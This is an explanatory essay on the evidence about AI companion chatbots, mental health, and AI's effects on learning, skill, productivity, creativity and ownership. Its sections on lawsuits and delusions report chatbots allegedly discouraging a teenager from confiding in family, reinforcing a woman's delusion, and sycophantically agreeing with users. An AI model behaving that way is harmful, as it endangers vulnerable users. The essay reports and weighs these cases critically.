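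Maladaptive daydreaming, which means fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life, is a less familiar risk. It was mentioned in 22 of the entries. One person had long daydreamed about a public figure and then found a bot that imitated him. A daydreamer normally has to invent both sides of a conversation, but the bot supplied one side and could surprise the user. Without a comparison group, these entries can't show how much more vulnerable daydreamers are than other users.

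Teenagers worry researchers most, because they are still learning how to handle their emotions and relationships. Some teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' study had created bots to act as a father or mother, and one asked whether it was healthy to rely on bots for missing parental guidance. The study included no adults, so it cannot show that teenagers are at greater risk. Among the adults whom Sun and colleagues surveyed, younger people scored slightly higher (the correlation with age was −0.15). Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025.

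### Overreliance without harm, and harm without overreliance

Chatbot use can harm people who aren't addicted, and heavy reliance doesn't always cause harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings are justified, separately from 35 harms to the person, their relationships or their wider social life. The researchers applied both lists to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika.

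At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but harm connected with the chatbot appeared in only 10.5%, or 12 conversations. Five conversations contained 61% of all the messages that showed any of the behaviours. Compulsively returning to the chatbot, the behaviour most like addiction, appeared once.

The list of behaviours is broad. The most common was sharing one's private life, as Ruth did when she described the quarrel with her sister. Another was treating the chatbot as a real companion, such as by asking a character about its life as a spy. Nguyen and colleagues argue that companies should respond to patterns that recur and build on each other. They don't claim that either behaviour is harmful alone.

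Some of the harm came from bad replies rather than too much closeness. A heartbroken man told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, and it asked for his name. He felt that nobody was listening. Counting only harms would leave out the benefit reported by another participant, who felt guilty for not spending enough time with a chatbot partner but also credited it with keeping them alive.

The two lists partly overlap, because one includes emotional dependence and the other includes dependency, so it is unsurprising that they often appear together. Nguyen and colleagues also left out 41 conversations that were pure roleplay, since a character's despair may not be the user's. That was sensible, but it leaves the study with little evidence about the largest group in Shen and colleagues' data.

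### Suicides

Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother alleged that he had become deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, withdrawn from other activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases. The settlement does not establish whether the chatbot caused his death.

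The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that it caused his death, saying that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide for years before he used it. Both sides could be right about what the transcripts contain, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still say something dangerous days later. Whatever a court decides about this case, there is good evidence of a defect, because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

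It is much harder to establish what would have happened without the chatbot. Suicide usually has several causes, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in despair. A chatbot could still contribute to the death of someone who was already suicidal, for example by talking them out of telling a parent. A chatbot may also prevent a suicide, and one participant credited a chatbot with keeping them alive. No study has established whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides overall.

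OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users, again around 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This does not mean that ChatGPT made them suicidal. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with 800 million users will have many such people among its users. The estimate does indicate how often the quality of a reply could matter.

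### Delusions

Journalists use "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis, to describe cases where people develop delusions, paranoia or suicidal thoughts during long exchanges with a chatbot. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reports on a paper from Northeastern University London and King's College London that links emotional relationships with chatbots to worsening mental health symptoms, harmful advice and self-harm. According to her headline, chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, but the paper draws on existing research, so its evidence about cause can be no stronger than that of the studies it relies on.

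In 2025, psychiatrists in San Francisco published the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. The case is unusually well documented because her doctors could read the conversations. The chatbot at first expressed doubt but later encouraged her and told her she wasn't crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. The transcripts show that ChatGPT reinforced her belief, but not whether she would have become ill without the chatbot.

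A chatbot could plausibly make delusions worse by agreeing with them. If a man tells his brother that the neighbours are sending him coded messages, the brother will probably object or look alarmed. A sycophantic chatbot may agree and ask what the messages say. The conversation can then add details to the delusion, and the chatbot's memory can carry them into the next conversation. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, point out that a chatbot adapts to its user, so the same person is dealing with a different chatbot in the 500th conversation than in the tenth. A company that tests only fresh conversations could miss how the chatbot behaves with a vulnerable user who talks to it every night.

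OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. As with suicide, some of them would have been ill without the chatbot.

### The state lawsuits

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

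A legal complaint presents one side's case, so it quotes the worst passages from what may be thousands of pages of chat. Researchers still value these documents because conversations with chatbots are otherwise private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon team that is reading court documents to learn how ordinary exchanges turned into serious incidents. This work can reveal warning signs worth testing for, but not how many people show the same signs and come to no harm.

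The states' central allegation is about what OpenAI told the public, which is easier to test than what went on in a user's mind. A court can compare the company's safety promises with what its staff knew at the time. The states could therefore win on that point without anyone establishing why a particular person died.

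## What makes creative struggle productive?

A teenager learning the piano may also practise for long hours, fail repeatedly and be unable to leave it alone, but her parents won't ask whether she is addicted. Such effort is productive if it improves the work, the person's ability, or both. Psychologists have found several ways it can do this, and many cases in which it achieves nothing.

### Desirable difficulties

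A student who has just reread a chapter may answer every question about it but remember little a week later. Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, distinguish performance, which a teacher can observe during a lesson, from learning, which lasts. They explain the gap with two kinds of memory strength. Retrieval strength is how easily you can recall something now, and storage strength is how firmly it is connected to other things you know. The place where you parked this morning has high retrieval strength but little storage strength. In their theory, recalling something adds less to its storage strength when recall is easy, so a little forgetting makes the next attempt more useful.

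Some conditions slow people down during practice but help them learn, and the Bjorks call these desirable difficulties. Examples include spreading study over several days, mixing topics, varying the conditions of practice, and testing yourself instead of rereading.

Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, tested mixing in a task where they expected it to hurt learning. They showed 120 students 72 paintings, six by each of 12 artists. For half of the artists, the six paintings appeared one after another, and for the rest they were mixed with other artists' work. The students then had to identify the artists of new paintings. In the first round of this test, they were right 61% of the time for artists whose work had been mixed and 35% of the time for the others. Guessing would have been right about 8% of the time.

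Most students didn't notice the benefit. Mixing different artists' paintings worked better for 78% of them, but 78% also said that seeing an artist's paintings together had been at least as good, so at least 56% were wrong about which method had helped them more. Seeing similar paintings together feels easier, and people seem to take that ease as a sign of learning.

Warnings don't help much. *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction* (Bjork and Bjork, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers told participants that 90% of people learn better from mixing, and most still believed that they were in the other 10%. However, medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt that they learned more from active sessions than from lectures. The researchers suggest that such experienced students may be better at judging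 their own learning.

Mixing also seems to help in school mathematics, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The Institute of Education Sciences' *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2016) describes a trial in which 787 students in 54 Florida classes worked through the same problems in different orders. On a surprise test a month after their last review, students who had mostly done mixed problems scored 61%, compared with 38% for the others. This is a difference of 0.83 standard deviations, which means a random student from the mixed group would outscore a random student from the other group about 72% of the time. Matlen's *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* reports that a replication in several states has found a difference of only 0.18 standard deviations among its first 813 students, just short of statistical significance. With that difference, the mixed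 student would score higher about 55% of the time. The replication is unfinished, but it covers a wider range of schools, so its result may be a better guide to what an ordinary school would gain.

"Many difficulties are undesirable during instruction and forever after," the Bjorks write, because a difficulty helps only if the learner knows enough to respond to it. A pianist might gain from switching between three pieces that she can half play, but someone who cannot yet read music would probably just get lost in all of them.

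### Productive failure

Failing to solve a problem can prepare people to understand the solution. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a study of 133 students aged 14 and 15 in Singapore, none of whom had learned about standard deviation. Some spent 40 minutes in groups trying to invent a formula to show which of three football strikers had scored most consistently over 20 years. The groups came up with about six ideas each, but none found the standard formula. Their teacher then compared their ideas and taught them the formula. The other students learned the formula first and practised using it, with the same teacher and the same number of lessons.

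On a test the next day, the students who had failed first were no worse at calculating a standard deviation, and they were better at explaining why the formula works and at solving a kind of problem nobody had taught them. One reason may be that they had already run into the difficulties the formula solves. For example, if you add up how far each year's goals were above or below the average, the pluses and minuses cancel out. A student who has made that mistake has a reason to care why the formula squares the differences.

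This study compared whole classes without assigning students at random, and it tested them the next day, which was too soon to show how long the benefit lasted. But Kapur and Tanmay Sinha later pooled 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. Students who tried problems before being taught scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on understanding and on new kinds of problem, so a randomly chosen one would outscore a randomly chosen student taught first about 60% of the time. The advantage rose to as much as 0.58 standard deviations in studies that closely followed Kapur's method. Because Kapur developed that method, independent confirmation of the higher figure would be useful.

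Most of this evidence comes from science and mathematics, and the benefit is larger for students in secondary school and beyond. A bad first draft could plausibly also prepare a novelist to understand an editor's advice, but these studies didn't test that.

Beginners can sometimes learn more from a worked example, which shows every step of a solution, than from attempting the problem. In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that students who had studied worked examples in algebra later solved similar problems faster, and with fewer mistakes, than students who had practised solving them. According to Sweller, a beginner has to keep so many unfamiliar things in mind while solving a problem that they have little attention left to notice how the solution works. As people learn more, worked examples lose their advantage and can even hinder learning.

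The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. The students in Singapore already knew about averages and graphs, so they had something to try, and they got a full explanation afterwards. Their progress also may not have depended on working without help. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a meta-analysis of ways to prepare for a lesson, found no significant difference between students who tackled a problem unaided and those who had some help.

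### Deliberate practice

People can do something for years without getting much better at it. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, argued that improvement requires tasks designed to produce it. The person has to be trying to improve, the task has to suit what they already know, and they need quick, informative feedback and many chances to try again. A batter may face only one or two pitches that test a particular weakness in a three-hour baseball game, but could work on that weakness over several hundred pitches in three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher.

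Ericsson and colleagues went further and claimed that practice largely explains why some people become so much better than others. Their evidence included a study of 30 violin students in Berlin, who estimated how many hours they had practised alone since childhood. Macnamara and Maitra repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland, using interviewers who didn't know how good each student was (*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, 2019). The table shows the average hours students had practised by age 18.

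| Group | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

The better groups in Berlin had always practised more, whereas the good violinists in Cleveland had practised more than the best ones. The Cleveland gap could be due to chance. Practice explained 26% of the variation in skill there, compared with 48% in the original study. A larger analysis also found that practice explained less than Ericsson had claimed. It explained 26% of the variation in skill in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and under 1% in professions, according to the summary in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara, 2016).

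These percentages describe differences between people, so a low one doesn't mean that practice is unimportant. If every student at a conservatory had practised for exactly 8,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences in their playing, even though none of them could have learned a concerto without it. The low figure for professions may also reflect how hard it is to measure performance at work. Ericsson and colleagues had already noted that work discourages practice, since mistakes are costly and people fall back on methods they trust.

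Ericsson objected that his critics had counted activities that were not deliberate practice. Macnamara and Maitra weaken this objection by showing that his definition sometimes required a teacher to design the practice and sometimes did not. When they measured both, practice designed by a teacher explained no more of the variation in skill than practising alone.

There is also little reason to think practice has to be miserable. The violinists in Cleveland rated practising alone 7.3 out of 10 for enjoyment, although Ericsson and colleagues wrote that practice "is not inherently enjoyable". That was close to the average for all the activities they rated (7.0), below playing alone for fun (8.5) and well above household chores (4.2). The same students rated practising alone the most useful thing they did for their playing.

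### Ideas that come late

A violinist can hear whether a passage is improving, but someone trying to think of ideas has less evidence of progress. In *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2015), 24 students spent ten minutes listing original things to eat or drink at a Thanksgiving dinner. They produced 21.8 ideas on average and expected to think of 9.8 more in another ten minutes, but they thought of 15.0. They were right that ideas would come more slowly, but they overestimated the drop. Independent raters also found the later ideas slightly more original (1.88 against 1.76 on a three-point scale).

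In another experiment, people worked on puzzles that required insight, such as finding the word that goes with "manners", "round" and "tennis" (it is "table"). They expected to solve 6.3 more puzzles in a second session and solved 8.7. People doing mathematics problems expected to solve 5.4 more and solved 5.1, so people were not pessimistic about all further work. Those who found the word puzzles harder underestimated themselves more, which suggests that they took the feeling of difficulty as a sign that they were running out of answers.

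*The creative cliff illusion* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2020) reports eight further studies in which people expected their creativity to decline over a session, but on average it stayed level or improved. According to Kellogg Insight's *Keep Brainstorming*, people who believed more strongly in this decline came up with fewer creative ideas, and experienced creators were less likely to believe in it. People probably expect the decline because their ideas come more slowly, which they mistake for a drop in quality.

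The sessions in the 2015 experiments lasted only minutes, and a more original dish is not always more appetizing. The findings are a good reason to spend another ten minutes on a list of ideas, but they aren't evidence about whether a novelist should spend another year on a book.

Creative work also rewards people unpredictably. Lucas and Nordgren cite an experiment in which people working on mathematics problems could tell when they were getting close to the answer, whereas people working on insight problems had little idea until just before they found it. A songwriter may write four dull choruses before a good one, and then nineteen before the next. Slot machines pay out just as irregularly, but a songwriter, unlike a gambler, can work out why an attempt failed and reuse a good line from it.

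### Why people value effort itself

People usually avoid effort if they can, but they also climb mountains and do crosswords by choice. In 2018, the psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola called this the effort paradox. Effort can put people off an activity, yet it can also make the result seem more valuable or be part of what they enjoy.

Robert Eisenberger proposed one explanation in 1992, which he called learned industriousness. If hard work has often led to rewards, the feeling of working hard becomes a little rewarding by association. In one of his earlier experiments, students cheated less on almost impossible anagrams if they had first worked on hard problems instead of easy ones. In 2022, Georgia Clay and colleagues tested the idea by tying some people's rewards to how hard they tried. When the rewards stopped, these people chose harder mathematics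 problems than people whose rewards had not depended on effort.

Effort can also make people value what they have made, which Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely named the IKEA effect in a 2012 paper. People who assembled a plain IKEA storage box offered an average of 78 cents for it, while others offered 48 cents for a preassembled one. This extra value depended on finishing. In another experiment, people who completed a box offered $1.46, but people whom the researchers stopped two steps before the end offered 59 cents. An unfinished box is less useful, which may explain part of that gap. But people who built a Lego set and then took it apart also lost the extra attachment, although the bricks were as good as before.

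The same effect can make people overvalue their own bad work. In an origami experiment, beginners offered about 23 cents for the paper animals they had folded, almost as much as the 27 cents other people offered for experts' pieces. Other people offered only five cents for the beginners' work.

Readers can also mistake effort for quality. In a 2004 study by Justin Kruger and colleagues, people rated the same poem higher if they believed that the poet had spent 18 hours on it instead of four. Suffering is no better as a measure of quality. A month of agonising over a chapter is a poor reason to keep it if the book doesn't need it.

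A lot of struggle is wasted, like an hour spent trying to fix a jammed printer. People may feel pleased when the printer works again, but they would have lost nothing if somebody else had fixed it.

### Five tests for any activity

Hard work, absorption and unpredictable rewards occur in both useful and useless activities, so none of them shows which kind a person is doing. The research above suggests five better questions, although nobody has tested them as a set.

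Creative struggle is more likely to be productive when feedback shows what to change. Ericsson and colleagues noted that repetition without feedback does little for accuracy. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. In *How minimal executive feedback influences creative idea generation*, feedback that steered people away from obvious ideas led them to more original ones, while feedback that steered them the wrong way made them less creative. For a writer, "something is wrong with the ending" is more useful than applause, and "the ending gives away the secret twice" is more useful than either.

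One test of productive struggle is whether it improves ability. The Bjorks' work suggests checking after a delay, since performance during practice can be misleading. The pianist could try the passage again next week without warming up on it first. An activity that fails this test can still be worthwhile if the work itself improves. A cabinetmaker with 40 years' experience may make a customer a good table without learning anything from it.

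Productive struggle requires difficulty that matches a person's skill. The right level changes as the person improves, so a worked example that helped in September may be a waste of time by March. Flow also requires this match, but a person can be absorbed in an activity without the match.

Whether creative struggle is productive depends partly on who makes the important decisions. The Bjorks warn that when you look up an answer you could have worked out, "you rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity". Other people can still help. Morgan and Ackerman's *Co-Creative Vulnerability* describes art teaching in which the teacher gives honest criticism and the student makes the final decision. Similarly, a pianist can let someone else turn the pages without losing anything, but she loses a good deal if they also decide how every phrase should sound.

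Creative struggle is more likely to be productive when the person has a standard outside their own excitement. People misjudge what they have learned, as the students in the painting experiment did, and overvalue what they have made, as the origami beginners did. They can correct these errors by listening to a recording of their work or getting a response from an editor or a paying customer. Editors and customers are sometimes wrong about new work, so an artist may reasonably overrule them, but it helps to know what they think first.

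The table applies the five tests to a pianist practising a hard passage and to someone playing a slot machine.

| Test | Pianist | Slot-machine player |
|---|---|---|
| Does feedback show what to change? | Yes. She hears which note went wrong | No. A loss gives no clue about how to win the next spin |
| Does ability grow? | Yes, if she can still play the passage next week | No. The thousandth spin takes no more skill than the first |
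| Does difficulty match skill? | Yes. She can slow down or work on fewer bars | No. There is no skill for it to match |
| Who makes the decisions that matter? | She chooses the fingering, speed and phrasing | The player chooses the stake and when to stop, and chance does the rest |
| Is there an outside standard? | Yes, such as a teacher or a recording | Yes. It is the player's bank balance, which usually shrinks |

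The last row shows that an outside standard helps only if the person checks it. A gambler who checked the balance after every spin would find it harder to mistake a small payout for a win. A pianist who never records herself can play the same wrong rhythm for years.

The tests apply to what a person is doing at the time, not to the instrument or the machine. If the pianist spends the evening on easy pieces she has known since childhood, her playing fails the tests of growth and difficulty, though there is nothing wrong with playing for fun.

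Passing all five tests doesn't make an activity safe, either. A serious poker player can study past hands, improve over the years, choose suitable opponents, make every important decision and keep honest accounts, yet still bet money they need for rent.

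## What happens to skill, quality and ownership when AI does the hard part?

A student, programmer or writer can give the hard part of a task to a chatbot and still have something to hand in. They may not learn the skill they would have gained by doing it themselves, or they may be free to do more interesting work. Most of the evidence comes from schools and software companies, because exam answers and working programs are easier to score than short stories.

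### Skill at school and at work

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

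The researchers varied only how the classes practiced. Some classes used only their notes and textbook, some also had GPT Base, which was much like ChatGPT, and others had GPT Tutor, which was given the correct solutions and the teachers' advice on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. For each chatbot, the score in the table is the average score of the classes without a chatbot plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

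| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by almost half but lowered exam scores by a sixth. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, and its safeguards prevented most of the harm to exam scores, but its users did no better in the exam than students with a textbook.

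GPT Base's wrong answers were probably not the main cause. It was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answers, but students who used it did not do clearly worse on exam problems when it tended to get the practice versions wrong. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", which suggests they skipped the work they were meant to practice. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, which would give students even less reason to work anything out.

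Something similar may be happening outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) draws on logs from the commercial maths platform ALEKS and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. FutureEd cautions that a single study can't settle how much students use AI for schoolwork or how much harm it does.

Adults who use AI while learning something for work can also learn less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them knew. Half had an assistant running on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%.

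The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower than the group without AI, a drop of about a quarter. Anthropic's summary of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), calls this 17% lower. A random programmer from the group without AI would outscore a random one from the AI group roughly 70% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be chance. The widest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because people working without AI made more errors and had to fix them.

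Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
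| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Nobody assigned people to these patterns, so better programmers may simply have asked better questions. The 86% comes from only two people. Still, the people who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything, and they scored about as well as people who had no AI. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows how much people remembered a month later.

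### Why the tutoring trials disagree

In the trials published in 2026, the effect of AI access on students' scores ranged from a clear benefit to an apparent loss, which suggests that AI doesn't always replace effort.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their maths lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had found. These classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than those with ordinary lessons, though the plausible range is 0.03 to 0.49. Of Gemini's messages, 76% contained guiding questions and only 2% gave a solution.

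Stronger students gained more. Google estimates that a student who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while one who began the same distance below gained about 0.06. Google was testing its own product, although an outside company wrote and ran the exams. The trial also tested a whole way of teaching, so the pair work and discussions may explain some of the gains.

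*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee where some grades practised maths on Khan Academy, an educational website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Students in those grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what the same practice produces without AI. Khanmigo was configured much like GPT Tutor, to coach students rather than give them answers, but students mostly ignored it. The typical student sent it a message on a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of those messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial is therefore much better evidence of whether children will ask a chatbot for help than of what they learn when they do.

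The worst result comes from a University of Maryland study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students in total, would add an AI study assistant to their courses. Compared with other sections of the same course, sections with the assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, 0.90 standard deviations lower.

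Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of the students who had the assistant ever used it, and around 40% of those used it once. If the whole effect on grades came through the users, each would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. The assistant may have changed courses in some other way, for example if instructors left it to answer questions they would have answered themselves. Or the two groups of instructors may have differed from the start, which can easily happen with only 15 in each group. Bartanen adds that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students instead of answering them, so calling it a "tutor" overstates what it did.

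*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Jing Liu wanted this study to appear alongside a more encouraging one, to show that AI in education is neither "all good" nor "all bad". In the other study, middle schoolers in Arizona who regularly used an AI maths tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all, though the regular users may also have been keener on maths.

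Guardrails can't fully explain these differences, because some students learn more with an ordinary chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students who could use ChatGPT scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found a gain of 0.23 standard deviations among 334 university students. The gain came mainly from students with unrestricted access rather than those who had to read on their own first.

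These results may differ from the Turkish one because the later tests required different things. The undergraduates had to understand an unfamiliar subject, and the chatbot's explanations of gene editing gave them more material to learn from. They also spent slightly more of their time reading and searching. The Turkish students had to carry out a method, and they missed the chance to practise it when they asked the chatbot for the answer.

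How people use the same chatbot matters too. Contractor and Reyes read the students' conversations and found that most had used ChatGPT to explain things, while 9% of its users had only asked it to do the work. In the first session, this group's essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but a week later, when the group wrote unaided, its essays scored 0.14 below. The group probably contained only six or seven people, and they chose how to use the tool. But Contractor and Reyes also list six experiments that randomly assigned learners to receive hints, prompts or written guidance towards better uses of the same tool. Test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

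Teachers may be able to do some of this steering. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations when instructors designed the AI for their own classes. Students mostly took supervised exams on paper, so they couldn't have got that gain by having AI answer the questions. *StudentBench* (2026) found that dedicated AI tutors and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test.

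What a person already knows probably affects how much they get out of AI help. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. A senior lawyer can see what is clever about a draft claim and learn from it. The students in Sierra Leone who already knew more also gained more.

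### Judging one's own progress

People who lose skill this way may not notice. The students who practised with GPT Base did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less. Those with GPT Tutor did no better than the textbook group but thought they had done significantly better. The students in Kornell and Bjork's painting experiment, which involved no AI, made the same mistake of taking ease for learning.

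Experience with AI may help students judge its effect more accurately. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on a later test by 25.5 percentage points, while students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0. The actual effect was 3.9 points.

Professionals can also misjudge how AI affects their speed. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

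The slowdown finding is out of date. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought they probably understated the benefit, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Models have improved a lot since then, so neither result is a guide to how much time AI saves today.

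The misjudgement is more likely to have lasted, because it doesn't depend on whether AI is slow or fast. Typing less and waiting more may make an hour feel shorter. Programmers also rarely do the same task both with and without AI, so nothing in ordinary work corrects the impression.

Quality can be as hard to judge as speed. Thomas describes giving up on two posts by an AI researcher whose blog Thomas had enjoyed for ten years, then discovering that the researcher had used AI to write them. The researcher believed that AI had made the writing faster without making it worse. One reader's opinion doesn't prove otherwise, but the researcher had no way to learn of it, since readers who give up on a post seldom say so.

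### How much more do people produce?

Records of finished work don't rely on self-assessment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, which suggests that developers weren't simply meeting the target with broken code.

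That is an impressive result, but both measures are rough. A developer who has to double the number of changes can split one large change into two small ones. Companies usually reverse a change because it breaks something, so code that works but is needlessly hard to maintain would not show up in the share of changes reversed. If that share stays constant while the number of changes doubles, somebody still has to deal with about twice as many reversals.

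The increase seems to get smaller at each step from writing code to customers using it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At those figures, each release would involve more than twice as much coding as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2). Some of that coding may have made the releases better, and some was probably waiting for a person to review it or went into things like Ronacher's unused tools. People also have limited time to try new software.

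Companies can easily observe staff using skills they already have, but output figures don't show whether junior staff are acquiring those skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock–formation gap". A firm whose senior developers learned their trade before 2022 could produce twice as much for years before noticing that nobody was replacing them. The paper claims only that current measurements would miss this, not that it is happening.

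### Better stories that resemble each other

In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories. Those by writers with access to five ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than stories written without AI. The usefulness score included whether the story was fit to publish. Less creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another.

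Each writer was better off, but readers of the whole collection got less variety. A writer who sees only their own story can't notice that loss. Suppose a model proposes the same twist 30% of the time for a certain plot. If ten novelists with that plot each ask once, there is an 85% chance that at least two will get the twist, and each may think it's original.

Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch found a similar loss of variety in brainstorming. In one experiment they examined, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine people who worked with ChatGPT independently called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

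Contractor and Reyes found no such effect. Essays by students with AI were no more alike than the others, and graders rated them 0.34 standard deviations higher. This may be because the students mostly asked ChatGPT to explain the subject, not to supply ideas. The researchers suggest instead that their essay questions allowed many valid answers, but that may be a less likely reason, since short stories also allow many. Students with the same topic had also received the same introductory reading, so even their essays written without AI probably had much in common.

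### Ownership

Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. The IKEA effect suggests that people who do less of the work will feel less attached to the result, and studies of writing with AI mostly support this.

The best-known study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and recorded their brain activity with EEG. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote a sentence from it, compared with two in each of the other groups. Sixteen of the 18 people who wrote unaided said the essay was fully theirs. In the ChatGPT group, nine said so and three said it wasn't theirs at all.

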